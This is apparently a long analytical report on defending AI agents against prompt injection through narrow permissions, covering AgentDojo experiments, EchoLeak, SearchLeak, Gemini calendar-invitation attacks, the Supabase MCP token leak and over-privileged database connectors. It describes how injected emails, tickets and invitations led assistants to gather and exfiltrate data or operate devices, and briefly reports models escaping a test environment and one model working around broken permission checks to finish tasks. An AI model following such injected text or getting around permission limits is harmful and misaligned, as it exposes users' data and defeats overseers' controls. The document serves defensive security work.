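Much of the research on prompt injection uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives the assistant a job involving fictional accounts and messages, such as paying a bill or summarizing a long chat, and hides an attacker's instruction in the results of the tool calls. It then scores separately whether the assistant finished the user's job and whether the attacker succeeded. The jobs come in four suites, covering office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

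Alhindi ran the banking and Slack suites, which contain 249 attack cases, three times each with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held every function and 7% of the time when it held only the functions the user's job required. The model still saw the full list of functions and tried 2,095 calls that it had no capability for, and the kernel refused them all.

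A model that follows an injected instruction may still carry out the attack badly, so the 7% partly reflects GPT-4o mini's own failures. To remove them, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did the user's job and then made every call the attacker's goal required. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available, and in 67 (27%) with only the functions the job needed. The 27% figure is the better one for planning permissions because it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or the model's mistakes.

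All 67 attacks used functions that the user's job needed. In the runs with the real model, about half of the surviving attacks used the payment function. The agent had this function to pay a bill, and the attacker could supply a different recipient because permission to send money didn't restrict who received it.

Even 27% is optimistic, because Alhindi took the list of functions for each job from AgentDojo's own solutions. A developer who has to grant permissions before seeing the job would probably grant more. The restriction may also have made the agent finish fewer jobs. Without any attack, it finished 58% with the restriction and 68% with every function. Alhindi found the difference statistically insignificant, but with only 37 jobs the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

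An ordinary gateway could have refused the same calls, but Alhindi used seL4 because the software enforcing a limit can itself fail. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the one proxy that connected it to the outside. The prototype does not yet have seL4's full guarantees because it is a debug build on an emulated machine, which the kernel's proofs do not cover.

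Muruaga forced the attacks in a different way, using all four AgentDojo suites. After the assistant's first legitimate call, the test software inserted the attack's own tool call, so it no longer mattered whether the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have fallen for the injection. A gateway outside the model compared each call with the assistant's scope, the declared purpose of the session and the actions it had already taken. For example, it could refuse to let an assistant send anything outside the company once it had read confidential documents. Across 609 pairings of a user's job with an attack, the results were:

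| Aim of the attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the suite | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The middle column falls short of 100% because some forced calls lacked something they needed, such as data the assistant had not yet read. Eighteen attacks got past the gateway. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's job, most often creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, which Muruaga's policy allowed because it had no rule against deleting after reading.

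The zero in the table depends on similar rules, which someone has to write in advance. In a separate test on 544 data-theft cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, Muruaga's complete set of rules stopped every attack. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The gateway also keeps no record of earlier sessions, so an assistant could read a document in one session and send it out in the next.

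Its checks on combinations stopped the forced payments in the banking suite, where limits on functions alone had let many of Alhindi's attacks through. But in ordinary AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of legitimate banking jobs completed fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when a simulated person could approve some of the refused calls. Across all four suites, the share fell by 13.9 percentage points without approvals and 8.6 with them.

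### Whether resistant models make the limits unnecessary

The models in these experiments were small, old or bypassed. If the strongest models of 2026 already ignore injected instructions, strict permissions might have drawbacks for users and protect them from very little.

Kodathala's trial of the aiAuthZ gateway gives this objection some support. The gateway runs on a separate machine and checks who sent the latest message and whether that person may make a given call with those arguments. On AgentDojo's banking suite, it permitted payments only to known payees. Kodathala tested Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 20 pairings of job and attack per condition, using one of the benchmark's standard attacks. No attack succeeded against either model, even with no defense. With the gateway, the share of jobs they completed when not under attack fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala acknowledges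 that the gateway did more harm than good in this test.

Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, also resisted the attack in an incomplete extra test by Hagverdiyev. In 487 valid decisions after reading the attacker's text, they made no request outside the task, so there were no such requests for the narrow tokens to block.

The 20-point loss in Kodathala's trial came from blocking one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The trial must therefore have included only about five attack-free jobs, too few to estimate a rate. But people do pay new suppliers, and a fixed list will always block those payments.

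The zero also overstates the models' resistance. When Kodathala replaced the gateway with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. Fable 5 finished none of the users' jobs when an attack was present, with or without a defense, so an attacker could stop the work without stealing anything.

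Other kinds of attack gave different results. Kodathala adapted eight scenarios from a study of live agents and ran each five times. Many of the scenarios involve orders from someone with no right to give them. Fable 5 never attempted the dangerous call, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted it at least once in four scenarios. In another test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a malicious instruction in a log of about 500 tokens (word fragments) but followed it when the log grew to 4,000.

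Developers' own tests of 2026 models show low but above-zero success rates for hidden instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August results, in which instructions hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says resistance to hidden instructions improved again in the next release. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, which is a reason to enforce permissions outside the model.

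Tests by outsiders tend to give higher rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people try to make leading models leak data or cause damage. Muruaga cites results from 272,000 of these attacks, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% across the 13 models tested. The average success rate was 19.6% in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included some older models.

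A rate of 3% offers little protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. At 2.94% per attempt, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts and about a 95% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one message will often ignore close copies of it, but attackers can vary their approach. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven professional testers spent 144 hours devising 2,894 attack strategies, 386 of which worked on at least one model. The total cost was about $20,000, or roughly $52 per successful strategy. A real attacker would probably pay more, because the testers could see the model's responses and tool calls, which a stranger writing to a support address usually cannot.

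The objection is more persuasive against limits that block something users want to do, such as a list of approved payees. As models become harder to fool, refusing every payment to someone off the list becomes harder to justify. Asking the user to confirm each new payee would be less restrictive, provided the requests are rare enough that people read them. But if an assistant only has to summarize an inventory file, removing its access to payroll doesn't inconvenience the user, however well the model resists attacks.

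## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant that reads whatever its user can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. Organizations were paying for about 15 million seats in February 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The experiments in the last section gave an assistant only the functions or files that one job needed, whereas Copilot can search anything its user has permission to open, whatever the question.

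### From a question to an answer

Microsoft gives the example of an employee who wants to find the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. Outlook or Word sends the question to Copilot, which first searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which programs reach an organization's data, and a semantic index. The index represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A keyword search for "praised" would miss a message that says "amazed", but the index can find it. Copilot adds the results to the question and sends everything to the language model. It then consults Graph and the index again before passing the model's answer to Outlook or Word.

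One level of the index covers the organization's text-based files in SharePoint Online, the suite's service for shared files and internal websites. Another covers the material an individual user works with, including their mailbox and the documents they have written or commented on. It does not cover shared mailboxes or archived mail. Copilot can also return messages from Teams chats and use whatever document is open, even one from a USB stick.

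The organization-wide index contains many files that a given employee is not allowed to open, so Microsoft filters the search results by that employee's permissions before the model receives any text. An injected instruction can change what the model searches for, but it cannot make the filter return a file that the employee has no right to view.

### The case for the user's own permissions

Microsoft defends this design mainly by arguing that it creates no new access. Copilot works through delegated access, and the app's own permissions cover mail, files and chats, so the user's rights set almost all the limits on what it can read. If an intern cannot read the board's minutes, the intern's Copilot cannot either, whereas an assistant running on a shared service account might be able to.

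Administrators also don't have to maintain a second set of rules for Copilot. If they remove someone from a project's site, that person's Copilot loses access too. Existing audit logs record which items Copilot used, and existing retention rules can cover its conversations.

A narrower design would also make Copilot less useful. People often ask it a question because they don't know which file has the answer, so they would struggle to choose the file in advance. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a token for one inventory file worked because the task also specified that file.

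Microsoft documents one departure from the principle in Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel. The agent checks the permissions of the person who asks, but Microsoft warns that it doesn't check those of everyone else in the channel. When a manager asks a question, the reply can therefore show a summary of a restricted file to people who can't open it. The manager sees a warning about this, and administrators can turn the agent off.

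### Files that were open but hard to find

Suppose the personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet on a site that every employee could open. Nobody noticed for years, because nobody knew the site existed. Then an employee asks Copilot what team leaders earn, and Copilot answers from the spreadsheet. The permission check worked correctly, because the employee was always allowed to open the file.

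This is oversharing, which means that more people have access to something than its owner intended. Microsoft acknowledges that generative AI "amplifies the problem and risk of oversharing". The risk depends partly on how the owner shared the file. If the owner shared it through a link that works for everyone in the organization, the file is added only to the individual indexes of people who have followed the link, not to the organization-wide index. Sites that everyone in the company can access are more dangerous, because Copilot can search them on behalf of an employee who has never visited them.

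The mistake is older than Copilot, and the organization should correct the site's permissions. But obscurity was protecting those files, if only by accident, and that protection disappears for every open site as soon as an employee gets Copilot. Correcting permissions takes much longer, because someone has to find each site's owner, ask who needs access and remove everyone else's. Microsoft supplies reports that list potentially overshared sites, and it advises organizations to share files with named people by default.

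### EchoLeak

A curious colleague is enough to expose overshared files. An outsider who hijacks an employee's Copilot can also reach everything that employee can, including overshared files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately showed Microsoft a way to do this, using a flaw they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, introduced the term "LLM Scope Violation" for the technique. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later reconstructed the attack from public reports.

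Anyone able to email an employee could supply the text. The attacker needed no account in the organization, and the employee didn't have to open the message or click on anything. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search returned the attacker's email along with internal material.

Copilot could access the employee's mail and any files the employee could open. The email instructed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its context.

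Getting the data out was harder. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the chat window. Copilot's answer contained an image whose web address included the stolen text, and the employee's program requested the image automatically. Microsoft had restricted the window to images from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Teams service that would contact outside servers on request. That service, a confused deputy much like the Tymshare compiler, delivered the text to the attacker.

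Each of these steps was permitted. Copilot was supposed to read the employee's mail, the employee had a right to the internal files, and the chat window was allowed to load images from Teams. Willison recognized the same lethal trifecta as in the GitHub case: private data, a stranger's text and a way to send information out. By the last section's count, one entry point (mail), three sensitive sources (mail, files and chats) and one exit make three paths. Taking SharePoint files away from Copilot would remove only one of these paths, while closing the exit would remove all three.

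Reddy and Gujral recommend combining defenses because they think no single measure is enough. They would restrict the addresses that the chat window can contact. They would also have Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks for it. They write that this default would make EchoLeak fail "by design", but they list it in their table of defenses as unable to stop the automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so both claims are untested. The first looks right to me for this attack, because without the email Copilot would have had no instruction to build the image.

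However, the rule also blocks some legitimate questions. Answering whether a client's latest request fits the project budget requires both the client's email and the internal budget, and every exception for such a question reopens the path the rule closed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and knew of no customers who had been attacked this way.

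Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close predecessor, a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link for the data to leave, whereas EchoLeak required no click. A similar attack in 2025 on ChatGPT's Deep Research, connected to Gmail, sent the data from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen no trace of it.

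### A calendar invitation that reached the boiler

In EchoLeak, Copilot only read and answered. Google's Gemini assistants could also take actions, and Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested how a stranger could exploit that ability. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts, using Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant.

The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Some calendars accept invitations from anyone, while others accept them only from known senders or after the user responds. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title and followed the instructions. In one scenario it deleted an event, which needed only the calendar's own tools. In others it turned on a boiler or opened the windows of the researchers' apartment. On Android phones it could also launch other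 apps, which let the attacker start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user or open a web address that leaked data.

Google had tried to keep these powers apart by giving Gemini a separate agent for each service. A central model, the orchestrator, decided which agent to call. The calendar agent could not call the home agent, and its context stayed private. But it had to report the user's events, including the attacker's event title, to the orchestrator, which could call every agent. Alhindi's accounts team had the same weakness, since the separation held only until one agent passed text to another with more authority.

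The study rates 73% of the threats it analyzed as high to critical risk. That number is easy to mistake for a success rate. Nassi and colleagues scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. For almost every attack this gives

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upward counts as "very likely". No factor measures how often Gemini obeys the instruction. Since nearly all the attacks have the same likelihood, the ratings differ mainly by the harm each attack would do, and 73% is roughly the share whose harm is at least moderate.

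Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had given the company videos of them working. Google also added defenses, including more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. The researchers expected the remaining risk to be very low to medium with mitigations in place.

Answering a question about this week's events requires only permission to read the calendar. If the host had withheld the home and app tools until the user asked for something that needed them, the invitation could still have led to a false or offensive answer, but the windows would have stayed shut. Filtering files by the user's permissions, as Copilot does, would not have helped, because the user was allowed to open the windows.

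### A form that fed an agent

Organizations can build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and choose which data and actions each agent can use. Capsule Security found that text typed into a SharePoint form could override such an agent's instructions and make it send data to an attacker's server, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) officially records the flaw as CVE-2026-21520.

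Anyone who could submit the form could put text in front of the agent, which meant employees for an internal form and potentially anyone for a form open to customers. The possible damage depended on what the agent's builder had connected to it. This makes the flaw harder to assess than EchoLeak, but it also gives the builder more control. An agent that files form submissions needs only to read the current submission and add a record to one list. If it must also send a confirmation, the host's code can fix the recipient so that the model can't choose it. Microsoft also offers separate accounts for agents, which would let an administrator enforce such limits outside the agent.

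Claw Times reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it, and that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking. If this secondhand account is accurate, it is a good reason to limit what data the agent can access and whom it can send it to, as well as patch the product. Capsule found a similar problem in Salesforce's Agentforce, and Salesforce responded by requiring a person's confirmation by default before an agent acts by email.

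### Giving Copilot less than its user has

An administrator can also narrow what the standard Copilot reads. The simplest measures apply to whole SharePoint sites. Restricted Content Discovery removes a site's files from organization-wide search and from Copilot without changing anyone's permissions. This restricts Copilot much more than it restricts employees, who can still open files they have permission to read if they know where those files are. Copilot finds files by searching, so it can't find a file that the search leaves out.

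Until the summer of 2026, this control still allowed a user's Copilot to show files that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared, which were often the sensitive files the user was working on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft has been closing this gap. Microsoft is also removing Copilot's buttons from the restricted sites.

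Restricted access control goes further and corrects the oversharing itself by closing a site to everyone outside a chosen group, including people who had permission before or who have a link. Microsoft's search did not fully apply these restrictions to its results until an update that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for late July.

A third site control, Restricted SharePoint Search, stops working after January 31, 2027. It limits Copilot and organization-wide search to a list of selected sites, and Microsoft offered it as a temporary measure for organizations still reviewing their permissions. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that the tool's settings will not carry over to the newer controls and that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. If an organization used the list to postpone its review, overshared files could appear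 in Copilot's answers again.

Sensitivity labels apply to individual files and emails. A label such as "Confidential" can encrypt an item and specify what each reader may do with it. The VIEW right lets a person read the item, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text from it. Copilot needs EXTRACT to summarize an encrypted item. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can link to the item but not provide its contents, so it has less access than the user.

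This protection is easy to lose by accident. The default permission level for an encrypting label, "Editor", includes EXTRACT, so if an administrator keeps the default, Copilot can still read the item. Whoever encrypted an item always keeps the EXTRACT right. Labels on a team or site do not pass down to the items inside it, and Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams chats.

Administrators can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy telling Copilot not to process items with certain labels, whether or not the items are encrypted. Office 365 for IT Pros tested one with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents, so even a working policy may reveal that an item exists.

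In early 2026 such policies failed for some mail. Customers reported on January 21 that Copilot was using confidential messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a coding error and was rolling out a fix by February 10. The messages were in the user's own mailbox, so the error did not show anyone a colleague's mail. But sent replies often include the messages they answer, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, and anyone who had hijacked Copilot in those weeks could have reached text that the administrator believed was off limits.

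The controls protect against different things. The table compares them for the salary spreadsheet and for an attack like EchoLeak that goes after the victim's mailbox:

| Control | Salary spreadsheet on an open site | Mailbox in an EchoLeak-style attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Content Discovery | Copilot cannot find it, but employees can still open it | No protection |
| Restricted access control | Only the chosen group can open it | No protection |
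| Encryption without EXTRACT | Copilot can link to it but not summarize it | Protects only messages encrypted this way |
| DLP policy | Copilot cannot summarize it if it has the right label | Protects only messages with the right label |
| Blocked exits | No protection | Keeps the data from reaching the attacker |

Blocking the routes by which data can leave is the only measure here that protects the entire mailbox while still letting Copilot read all of it, but it is difficult to get right. In June 2026, the data security company Varonis (2026) disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a link could expose a victim's email, calendar and files, including security codes sent by email. Microsoft has since fully mitigated the attack.

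In SearchLeak, unlike EchoLeak, the link itself contained the attacker's request, which Copilot treated as the user's own question. Keeping outside email away from internal files, as Reddy and Gujral propose, would not have stopped the attack, because it did not depend on an email in Copilot's search results. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack got around the list of approved addresses through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose servers could be made to send a request elsewhere. EchoLeak had used the Teams service in much the same way a year earlier. To stop data from leaving this way, Microsoft has to check where each approved service will send a request, as well as which services are on the list.

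## Database connectors: assistants that share a powerful service credential

Microsoft filters Copilot's search results by the permissions of the person who asks. A connector to a company database often has no such filter, because it logs in with the same service account for everyone.

### Two identities behind one query

Most business databases take commands in SQL, a language in which SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them and DROP TABLE removes a whole table. A database connector usually gets a username and password from its configuration, opens a connection and sends SQL over it. Either the model writes the SQL or the connector builds it from the arguments of a tool call.

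*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two identities behind a connector's query. The database principal is the account that logged in, and the execution principal is the connector process that sent the query. The database can tell connectors apart if each has its own account, but connectors that share an account appear as one principal.

Suppose a company runs a reporting connector that only reads, a ticket connector that reads and adds replies, and a maintenance connector that changes the structure of tables. They need the sets of permissions N₁, N₂ and N₃. An account that serves all three must hold

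N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃

and each connector gets the whole union, so the reporting connector can drop tables. In the GitHub example, the permissions added up because one assistant held many tools. These three connectors could serve three assistants that share no context, and each assistant would still have the combined permissions of all of them. The audit log would record the same account name for every query.

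Ma and colleagues demonstrated the resulting failure with a reporting connector whose credential had administrative rights. Injected text led the connector to drop a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted this as a valid command from an authorized account.

### Row-level security and the role that skips it

By default, a PostgreSQL account with permission to read a table can read every row in it. Row-level security adds a condition that the database checks for each row. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes an example table of client accounts with a column that names each account's manager. The policy is "manager = current_user", so a manager who asks for the entire table receives only her own clients. If the owner turns on row-level security but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows.

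Like Copilot's filter, a row policy protects data even when an attacker chooses the query, but only if the database can identify the person making the request. When everyone's requests come through one service account, "current_user" always returns that account.

The policies also don't apply to superusers, roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute or, normally, the table's owner. A backup job, for instance, needs this exemption because it has to copy every row.

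Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, gives its customers two kinds of key. According to Supabase's *API keys*, a publishable key can go in a web page because it reaches only what the row policies allow. A secret key is for servers and maps to a role called service_role, which has the BYPASSRLS attribute and full access to the project's data. Supabase recommends a separate secret key for each server component, so that a leak means replacing only one key. But all of these secret keys map to the same role, so the database treats five components with five keys as one principal.

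### The Supabase demonstration

In the summer of 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed what an outsider could do with an assistant that held this role. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes their scenario. A developer connects Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, to a support system that runs on Supabase and asks the assistant to list the latest tickets.

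Any customer who could file a ticket could put text in front of the assistant. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that the public form used a role that could only create the customer's own ticket and messages, while support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's assistant had the service_role key, which made it the most privileged party in the system, and it received text from an attacker who had the least privilege.

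With that key, the assistant could run SQL on any table. The ticket directed it to a private table of integration tokens. The assistant then added the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read. The reply to ticket 4182 in the first section exposed data the same way.

The connector has a read-only mode, which runs every query as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write. This mode would have blocked the new message. Supabase's documentation already recommended it, as Willison acknowledges. But as with GitHub's read-only mode, the assistant could still have read the tokens and leaked them through another connector. An account that could read only the ticket tables would have kept the tokens out of the model's context.

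Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that the connector "bypasses" row-level security. It argues that the policies stay fully enforced, although the connector may run at a higher privilege, as it did here. This describes the connector accurately, but the higher privilege is exempt from the policies, so they did not protect the tokens. Supabase also reported no known case of a customer losing data this way. It had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tested the warnings on weaker models, and it concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

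The company's main advice was never to connect an assistant to production data, the live data of real customers. It also observed that many people who build apps alone with AI have no separate test database, so they are unlikely to follow that advice. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a more recent version of the connector's documentation, permits production access when a task requires it, and recommends read-only mode and the narrowest query that will answer the question. Users have to choose these limits themselves. If they don't name a project, the connector can access every project in their organization, according to Supabase.

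The newer documentation also describes a confirmation prompt for destructive SQL, with a warning that it may miss some operations. The prompt probably wouldn't have appeared in the General Analysis scenario, where the assistant read one table and added a row to another without destroying anything.

### What 254 connectors ask for

To find out how common such broad credentials are, Ma and colleagues started with 10,862 MCP servers in two public collections. They identified 272 that work with SQL databases and obtained the code for 254 of them.

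For each connector, they compared the permissions its setup instructions call for with the SQL operations in its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading data, changing data, and administration (such as creating or dropping tables). They counted a connector as over-provisioned if its instructions called for a higher class than its code used.

By this measure, 207 of the 254 (81.5%) requested too much access. Forty-seven explicitly requested root, superuser or "all privileges", and 31 of those contained only SELECT and INSERT operations. One recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata.

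The 81.5% may be too high, because the comparison leaves out queries that exist only at run time. Some connectors offer a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. The code of such a tool may contain few operations to count, even though its developer could reasonably say that it needs broad permissions. The three classes also miss some excess permissions, because a connector that needs one table but requests read access to the whole database stays within the reading class and doesn't count as over-provisioned. The study also measured the permissions that the instructions request, and a careful administrator may grant fewer.

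Full control is harder to justify for the 31 connectors that requested it but only read and insert rows. Even if a few of them build other queries at run time, root access allows far more than queries on an application's tables.

Ma and colleagues also found hardcoded credentials in 46 repositories (18.1%), after excluding placeholders that could not be used to log in. One connector used a root password written in its own code when the user had not set one. Anyone can copy such a password from a public repository, and it remains in the repository's history even after it is deleted from the current version.

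### Open connectors and ordinary cloud programs

An attacker doesn't need prompt injection if the connector accepts requests from anyone. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find possible connectors, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that answered correctly, 3,233 (about 41%) required no authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth.

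The survey covers remote connectors of every kind, and most of the open ones the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a customer-records system meant for a company's internal use, and it let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. When an open connector holds a service credential, the database's login check does not keep strangers out, because the connector logs in for them.

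Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. These were the ones that outsiders could register with and test, so the result doesn't cover servers behind strict company controls.

Developers were granting software too many permissions long before they began connecting assistants. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications for Amazon's cloud, made up of small functions that run on demand. They used a program to compare the permissions in each application's configuration with the calls in its code. In total, the applications had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896.

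That ratio of 284 to 1 overstates the typical case. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed. Most of the total comes from wildcards, such as a single line that permits every operation on a storage service. The 184 applications that used them averaged 2,878 permissions each, which works out to about 98% of all permissions granted.

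The study also found that in 88.6% of the applications, one policy covered all the functions, which is the cloud equivalent of sharing a database account. One task-management program had five functions that each needed only one permission, but every function had the same six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

The tool can miss calls that go through outside code libraries, so some of the "unneeded" permissions may be necessary. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran several applications with the reduced permissions, they found one function that the reduction had broken.

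Over-granting permissions is therefore an old habit, and developers of database connectors seem to share it. It is more dangerous in a connector because the connector may run SQL that a model wrote after reading a stranger's ticket, whereas an attacker generally has to find a bug in a cloud function's code or libraries to use its surplus permissions.

### A separate account or a limit on each process

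The conventional remedy is to give each connector its own database account with only the permissions it needs. The ticket connector's account might be able to read tickets and add replies but not access the token table. The database enforces these permissions itself, can apply row policies to the account, and records which connector sent each query.

Ma and colleagues call separate accounts a "strong baseline", but point out that someone has to coordinate identities and policies across the connector, its deployment and the database. Pasting in a connection string that already works is easier. On Supabase, the owner needs a separate PostgreSQL role, because another secret key would have the same role as the existing one.

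Their own system, MAP, leaves the shared account in place and limits each connector process. An administrator describes the process, for instance by its program name and user ID, and assigns it one of three ceilings:

| Ceiling | SQL operations allowed |
|---|---|
| Read-only | SELECT |
| Write | SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE |
| Admin | All of these, plus CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE (which empties a table) |

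MAP runs a small program in the kernel of the Linux operating system, at the point where a process hands over data to send. The program checks whether the process is on its list and whether the data is going to a known database. If so, it finds the SQL in the message and reads the first keyword. With C(m) as the class of message m and P(p) as the ceiling of process p, the rule is:

Allow(p, m) if and only if C(m) ≤ P(p)

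The kernel blocks any message that exceeds the ceiling. Because this check happens outside the connector, a hijacked assistant can't override it. The database still applies its own permissions to any query that passes.

In a repeat of the staged attack, MAP allowed the reporting query and blocked the command to drop the table, although the credential permitted both. Ma and colleagues then ran MAP with 123 of the connectors from their survey. The legitimate operations they tried still worked, and MAP blocked operations above each ceiling. They could not get the other 131 connectors to run.

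MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query, too little for someone waiting for a language model to notice. The delay was larger for the slowest 1% of queries, with the 99th-percentile time rising by 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second, which would matter mainly for a connector that serves many users at once.

The larger drawback is how little MAP distinguishes within a class. The comparison below assumes that the Supabase scenario had used each arrangement in turn:

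| Arrangement | Read the token table | Add a message to the ticket | Delete tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service_role key | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Same key, MAP read-only ceiling | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Same key, MAP write ceiling | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Separate account that reads tickets and adds messages | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Separate account that only reads tickets | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

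An assistant that answers tickets needs to write, and MAP's write ceiling would not have prevented any part of the leak. The separate account would have prevented it, because it can exclude a table. The same weakness in MAP affects the 31 connectors that only read and insert rows, because MAP has to give them the write ceiling, which also lets them delete rows.

The prototype has other gaps. It classifies a message by its first keyword, without checking what the rest would do. It treats an unfamiliar keyword as administrative, which is cautious but could block a harmless query. It passes messages in a format it can't decode straight to the database. The design also assumes that the connector runs on the same machine as the database, which rules out many hosted services.

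Separate accounts protect better wherever an administrator can create them. MAP is more useful for a company that runs several connectors on one old account and can't change the account's permissions without breaking something. It can stop the reporting connector from dropping tables while the maintenance connector keeps working as before.

Neither remedy makes a leaked password safe. MAP limits only the processes it monitors, so a thief who copies a root password from a public repository can use it from another computer with its full privileges. The owner has to replace the password, which is easier if only one connector uses it.

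## Coding agents that run as the developer

A connector's database password opens one database, but a coding agent on a developer's laptop can usually reach much more: source code, cloud accounts, keys for production servers, and any database password saved in a file. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are embedded assistants that work in a terminal or an editor, where they read a project, change its files and run commands. On a laptop they run under the developer's account, not their own, so the agent "runs as you", as Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*.

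### What a process inherits

When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the operating system runs the agent, and every command it issues, under the developer's user ID. When the agent or one of its commands tries to open a file, the system checks whether that user may open it. The agent can therefore normally open the developer's other projects and private keys too.

The new process also gets a copy of the terminal's environment variables. These are named settings that programs read at startup, and developers often put passwords and access keys in them.

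Signed-in command-line tools give the agent further access. If the developer has signed in to GitHub's command-line program, the program has saved a token, and any process with the developer's user ID can run the program. The agent can then create a repository with one command, without finding or reading the token.

Finally, the agent shares the laptop's network connection. If the developer is connected to the company's private network, the agent can contact servers that are closed to the public internet.

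The makers restrict this inheritance in different ways. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which Claude Code needs the user's approval for every file change and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these approval prompts with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and runs in a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system that typically confines it to the current project folder. The folder limit applies mainly to writing. Codex can still read files elsewhere on the computer, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*.

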